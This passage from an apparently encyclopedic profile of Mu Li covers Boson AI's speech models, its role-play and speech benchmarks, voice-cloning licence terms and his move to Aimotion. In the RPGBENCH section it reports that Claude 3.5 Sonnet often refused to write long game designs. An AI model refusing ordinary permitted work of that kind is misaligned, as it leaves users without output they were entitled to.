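Li has posted less often since he founded Boson AI, and his teaching now overlaps more with his business. In July 2025 he returned to Bilibili with a video on how to teach a language model to speak, using Boson's audio model as the example. In September 2026 he took questions from users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, according to *快去提问！沐神空降小红书，在线答疑* (2026), an article on the portal NetEase. Two months later, when he joined Aimotion, he said the next stage of AI depended on using it in complex businesses.

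Little is on record from Li, in Chinese or English, about AI safety, alignment or regulation.

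## Boson AI since 2023 and the post at Aimotion

Boson AI is a start-up in Santa Clara, California, that makes speech models and sells voice agents, which are programs that speak with customers. Li founded it in 2023 with Alex Smola, his PhD adviser. Smola is chief executive and Li is chief technology officer.

### Founders and early colleagues

Press reports differ on who founded the company. Herrera's Fortune article *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* (2026) calls Smola "the founder" and does not mention Li. Chinese reports call Li a co-founder, and two of Boson AI's job advertisements, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation* and *Member of Technical Staff, Modeling*, name Smola and Li as the two founders. The biography that SCAI published in December 2023 also calls Smola a "cofounder", which implies at least one other. Herrera was writing a profile of Smola and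 probably simplified the story.

Shuai Zheng lists himself on his homepage as a third co-founder, from March 2023. He led work on distributed systems and LLM training at AWS until February 2023. He was probably part of the founding team, but the company's advertisements don't give him the same status as Smola and Li. Yi Zhu also came from Amazon.

The evidence for Li's title at Aimotion is weaker. It comes from Chinese reports of his appointment published in November 2026, such as DoNews's brief *李沐加入Aimotion 出任联创兼CTO* (2026), and these probably all draw on one announcement. Nothing contradicts the title, though.

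### From role-play to speech

Boson AI started with text. An early advertisement describes the business as "large language tools for interaction and entertainment". In June 2024 the company released Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a chat model tuned to play characters while following ordinary instructions.

In his 2024 talk, Li complained that companies struggle to tell whether a role-play model has improved. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by testing whether language models can design and run text-based role-playing games. Li and Smola are the last two of the paper's 11 authors.

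Each game in the test keeps track of numbers, such as how much a character trusts the player. An event can happen only when these numbers meet a condition, and the event then changes the numbers. For example, a character might reveal a secret only once trust reaches 5. An ordinary program can therefore check the rules without a human or a language model. The program starts from the opening numbers, tries every available event, and explores up to ten million situations. A game passes if every event can happen and the player can both win and lose.

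Yu and colleagues asked five models to create a game around each of 100 fictional characters. GPT-4o made 49 valid games, DeepSeek V3 made 38 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 33. Gemini 1.5 Pro made only four, because its games often got stuck before reaching an ending. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one, but its score is a poor measure of its ability to design games. 95% of its answers failed the format check, often because it refused to write something so long. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to produce the five example games given to every model.

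In the second half of the test, models ran valid games for ten rounds with a simulated player who chose actions at random. A program again checked the rules, while GPT-4o scored the story and the choices from 1 to 5, including those in its own games. Human raters agreed with the automatic scores on some qualities but not others. The models told engaging stories but often lost track of the rules, especially in long or complex games. All of these models are now out of date, and none was made by Boson AI.

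By 2026 the company had moved to speech. Its home page, *Turn voice interaction into business advantages*, offers voice agents for sales and customer support. Smola told Herrera that he had started the company after seeing the industry move beyond text. The early advertisements don't mention audio, so the focus on voice probably came later than his account suggests.

Boson AI released the speech model Higgs Audio v2 in 2025 and version 2.5 in January 2026. Version 2.5 has only a billion parameters, according to its Microsoft catalogue entry, *Higgs Audio v2.5*. The company released a speech-to-text model for 94 languages in March and a text-to-speech model, Higgs Audio v3 TTS, in June. It now calls the latter Higgs TTS 3.

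### How Higgs TTS 3 turns text into speech

Higgs TTS 3 has about four billion parameters. LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026), by the team that built software to run it, explains that it starts from Qwen3-4B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. To speak in a particular person's voice, it works as follows:

1. A tokenizer turns a short recording of the voice into codes. It cuts the sound into frames of 40 milliseconds and describes each frame with eight codes, each taken from its own list of 1,026 entries.
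2. The language model reads these codes together with the text it has to speak. Developers can add tags to the text for emotion, speed, pauses or laughter.
3. The model predicts codes for new sound, adds them to what it has already read, and repeats, much as a chatbot writes one word after another. It staggers the eight codes for each frame over successive steps, so it can take the earlier codes into account when it chooses the later ones.
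4. A decoder turns the codes back into a sound wave with 24,000 samples per second.

The codes make sound manageable for a language model. Predicting the sound wave directly would take 24,000 steps for each second of speech, while predicting frames takes about 25. Each code carries about ten bits, so a second of speech takes about 2,000 bits, compared with 384,000 for uncompressed 16-bit audio.

Higgs TTS 3 can also start speaking before it has the whole sentence, such as while a chatbot is still writing its answer, because it alternates between chunks of text and chunks of audio. In LMSYS's tests on one Nvidia H100 chip, it took an average of 617 milliseconds to produce a complete clip of about four seconds. With 16 requests at once, it produced 62 seconds of speech every second.

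Boson AI's model card, *Higgs TTS 3*, doesn't give the amount of training data. The company trained version 2 on more than 10 million hours of audio, according to its *Higgs TTS 2*. It cleaned and labelled the recordings automatically with speech recognisers, sound classifiers and its own audio model. Version 2 had 5.8 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion in a language model based on Meta's Llama 3.2 and 2.2 billion in extra audio layers. These layers process only the audio codes, so the model needs no more computation per step than Llama alone.

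Li's own part in these models is hard to measure. LMSYS lists him first among the Boson AI contributors to Higgs TTS 3, while Boson AI's launch post, *Higgs Audio v3 TTS* (2026), lists him last of 14. Either position could mark a senior person. In Boson AI's file repository for the model, *higgs-tts-3-4b*, accounts called "muli" and "smola" appear beside a change to the licence and the model's name. That suggests Li was still involved in the details of releases, but not that he designed or trained the model.

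### Licence and cloned voices

Anyone can download Higgs TTS 3, but the licence limits how they can use it. Research and non-commercial use are free. Podcasters, video makers and other creators can also earn money from what they make with it if they credit Boson AI. A business must buy a licence to build the model into a product or offer it as a service. The model is therefore open-weight, but not open source in the usual sense. Boson AI used the term "open-sourcing" for version 2, but a copy of its model card, Boson AI's *Higgs Audio V2*, lists the licence as "other" instead of naming a standard open-source one.

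The model can copy a voice from a short clip, so the licence bans cloning without consent, impersonation, fraud and election deception. Users must also disclose that audio is AI-generated where the law or other rules require it. These terms give Boson AI grounds to act against violators it catches, but they can't stop someone from running the model in private. The model card describes no technical protection, such as a consent check or a hidden watermark in the audio.

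Cloning a voice takes little effort with the sample code on the card for version 2. One example copies a voice from a file called "macron.wav", apparently a recording of the French president, and uses it to speak a new sentence, with no note on the card about whether he agreed.

### EmergentTTS-Eval and the scores

Researchers usually test speech models by running their output through a speech recogniser and counting the transcription errors. This catches mumbling and skipped words but misses faults such as a cheerful voice reading sad news. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests for such faults. All five authors, including Li and Smola, worked at Boson AI.

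The test has 1,645 pieces of text in six categories: emotions, foreign words, questions, complicated sentences, difficult pronunciation (such as web addresses and formulas), and paralinguistics (sounds such as sighs and stuttering). For most categories, Manku and colleagues began with 20 sentences that people had written for an earlier test. They used language models to add 50 more, then made all 70 harder in three rounds. They kept the versions from every stage, which gave 280 per category.

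Each set of recordings lasts about seven hours, which would be slow and expensive for people to mark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore acts as judge. It listens to the same text from two systems in random order, one of them always OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. It explains what each did well or badly, gives each a score from 0 to 3, and picks a winner or declares a tie. The final score is

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

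A system with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses scores 60%, and one that matches the OpenAI baseline scores 50%.

Scores in the original paper ranged from 8.90% to 65.17%. GPT-4o's audio model scored highest overall and reached 88.84% for emotions. Manku and colleagues report that the judge's rankings correlated highly with people's preferences. Instructions and the choice of voice could also change scores. When the researchers told gpt-4o-mini-tts how to read each category, it scored 56% against the same model without those instructions.

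The paper didn't test any Boson AI models, but the company has since used the benchmark to promote its own. For version 2 it published results in only two of the six categories, 75.7% for emotions and 55.7% for questions. For Higgs TTS 3 it published all six, with the same reference recordings for every model:

| Category | Higgs TTS 3 | Best of the five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 53.75% | 61.07% (OmniVoice) |
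| Foreign words | 48.75% | 35.18% (MOSS-TTS-v1.5) |
| Paralinguistics | 68.57% | 53.75% (Fish Audio S2 Pro) |
| Complex pronunciation | 25.10% | 30.00% (Qwen3-TTS-1.7B) |
| Questions | 61.43% | 55.00% (Fish Audio S2 Pro) |
| Syntactic complexity | 60.71% | 47.32% (MOSS-TTS-v1.5) |
| Overall | 53.65% | 43.89% (MOSS-TTS-v1.5) |

Boson AI deserves some credit for publishing the two categories it lost. But its researchers wrote the test, and its staff chose the rivals and ran the comparison, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent test would be. The emotions score fell from version 2 to version 3, but the two runs used different voices, so the fall doesn't show that the model got worse.

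Scores on the test depend heavily on who runs it. Boson AI gave a rival model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, 43.80% overall, while the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Fish Audio's S2 model 81.88%. Fish Audio first had another Gemini model rewrite all the texts to bring out S2's ability to follow instructions, whereas Boson AI used the texts unchanged and added no tags. Both approaches measure something reasonable, but the two scores can't be ranked together.

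In Boson AI's tests, Higgs TTS 3 got 1.11% of words wrong on Seed-TTS, a public English and Chinese test, compared with 1.21% for the best rival. On the company's own test of 111 languages, it practically tied with OmniVoice, at 3.61% to 3.63%. Boson AI reports that the LMSYS team reproduced its results. LMSYS gives the same error rates but counts 9 and 23 languages in two of the tests where the company counts 13 and 32, so it is unclear whether the two teams tested the same things.

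In the most independent check, Artificial Analysis' *Higgs Audio V3 TTS Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gives the model a rating of about 1,036, based on listeners' votes between pairs of recordings. As in chess, the rating doesn't show whether the model is good unless it is compared with competitors' ratings.

### Higgs RealTime and the business in 2026

By July 2026, Boson AI had raised $70 million, according to Herrera. Its backers include the Chinese entrepreneur Su Hua and the venture arm of the Singaporean investment firm Temasek. The company was first seeking customers in finance, telecommunications, healthcare and insurance, and offered to let them run its models in their own data centres. Banks and hospitals might want this because they could keep recordings of their customers in-house.

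The company's main new product was Higgs RealTime, its first speech-to-speech model, which answers spoken input in speech. Herrera wrote on 27 July that Boson AI was "set to release" it. It has since become available to developers, at least as an online service. Pipecat's *Boson Higgs Realtime*, an instruction page from a maker of voice-agent software, explains how to connect to it with a key from Boson AI. The service can handle interruptions, transcribe what the user says and call other programs. The page is undated, so the exact release date is uncertain.

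There don't seem to be any outside tests of Higgs RealTime yet. Boson AI maintains the Pipecat connection, which Pipecat says it does not test. The listener ratings and benchmark scores above are for the text-to-speech models.

Smola told Herrera that Boson AI's models were "about an order of magnitude more affordable" than competitors', and the company put the cost at one-tenth. Neither named the rival products or their prices. The LMSYS measurements make low costs believable for speech generation. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and produces 62 hours of speech in that time, an hour of speech costs about five cents. But a live voice agent also has to process incoming speech and generate a reply, and its chip will sometimes sit idle. The claim could be right, but testing it would require comparing price, speed and quality on the same conversations.

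Boson AI also faces strong competition from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which all announced new voice models in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time. Boson AI is trying to sell to businesses that make large numbers of routine calls, where a lower price would help a small company most.

### Aimotion

In November 2026, Li also became co-founder and chief technology officer of Aimotion, a Silicon Valley company that sells AI tools for sales and marketing. It specialises in marketing expensive products that people take a long time to choose, especially cars, and operates in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Its Octo products find potential buyers, stay in touch with them over long periods and analyse data from different platforms. Aimotion has announced work with Google Cloud on car marketing.

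Aimotion had recently raised tens of millions of dollars in a Series A round led by BAI Capital, according to 新智元. The company already had products and customers when it announced Li's appointment, so the title "co-founder" probably reflects his seniority or a stake in the company more than a role in starting it.

Li is keeping his post at Boson AI, and the two companies plan to work together. Boson AI will provide the underlying models, and Aimotion will contribute its sales experience. The arrangement makes sense for Boson AI, which already offers a voice agent for sales and could use a partner with access to car buyers. In his forecast about AI in complex businesses, made when he joined Aimotion, Li also mentioned getting the full value out of commercial agents. He has an obvious interest in that forecast coming true because he holds senior posts at two companies that sell such agents.

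Most public information about the appointment comes from the companies. 量子位's *李沐加盟的Aimotion，是一家什么AI公司？* (2026) describes the joint project in almost the same words 新智元 used the day before. Matching reports from several outlets are therefore good evidence of what Aimotion announced, but not of how well its products work.

The joint project is an "industrial world model". A world model predicts how a situation, usually a physical one, will change. It might predict where water will flow in a generated video or what the next car will do. Aimotion wants to predict how customers and businesses behave, by modelling business rules, customer decisions, and cause and effect in sales.

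新智元 gives the example of a customer who keeps asking about finance. The customer might be worried about the monthly payment, the interest rate or the value of their old car. A chatbot that only answers questions would quote the finance terms again. An agent with a good world model would try to work out which worry it is, then decide whether to suggest a test drive or first value the old car for part exchange.

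Aimotion hasn't explained how its model will do this, but world models generally estimate

P(s′ | s, a)

which is the probability of a new situation s′, given the current situation s and an action a. Here, s would be what the agent knows about the customer and a would be its next move. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that the customer visits the showroom after a part-exchange estimate, and 15% after an invitation to a test drive. The agent would send the estimate first. It could also predict several moves ahead, which would be useful for a sale that takes weeks.

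The business rules should be the easier part, because a dealer can list its prices and finance terms exactly. Customers' reactions are harder to learn from past sales. Salespeople tend to offer test drives to people who already seem keen, so the records would make test drives look more persuasive than they are. A model trained on those records could recommend too many test drives. To avoid this, Aimotion would probably need to run trials that randomly assign different follow-ups to similar customers.

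Aimotion said it would give technical and product details later. None seem to have appeared by early December 2026.
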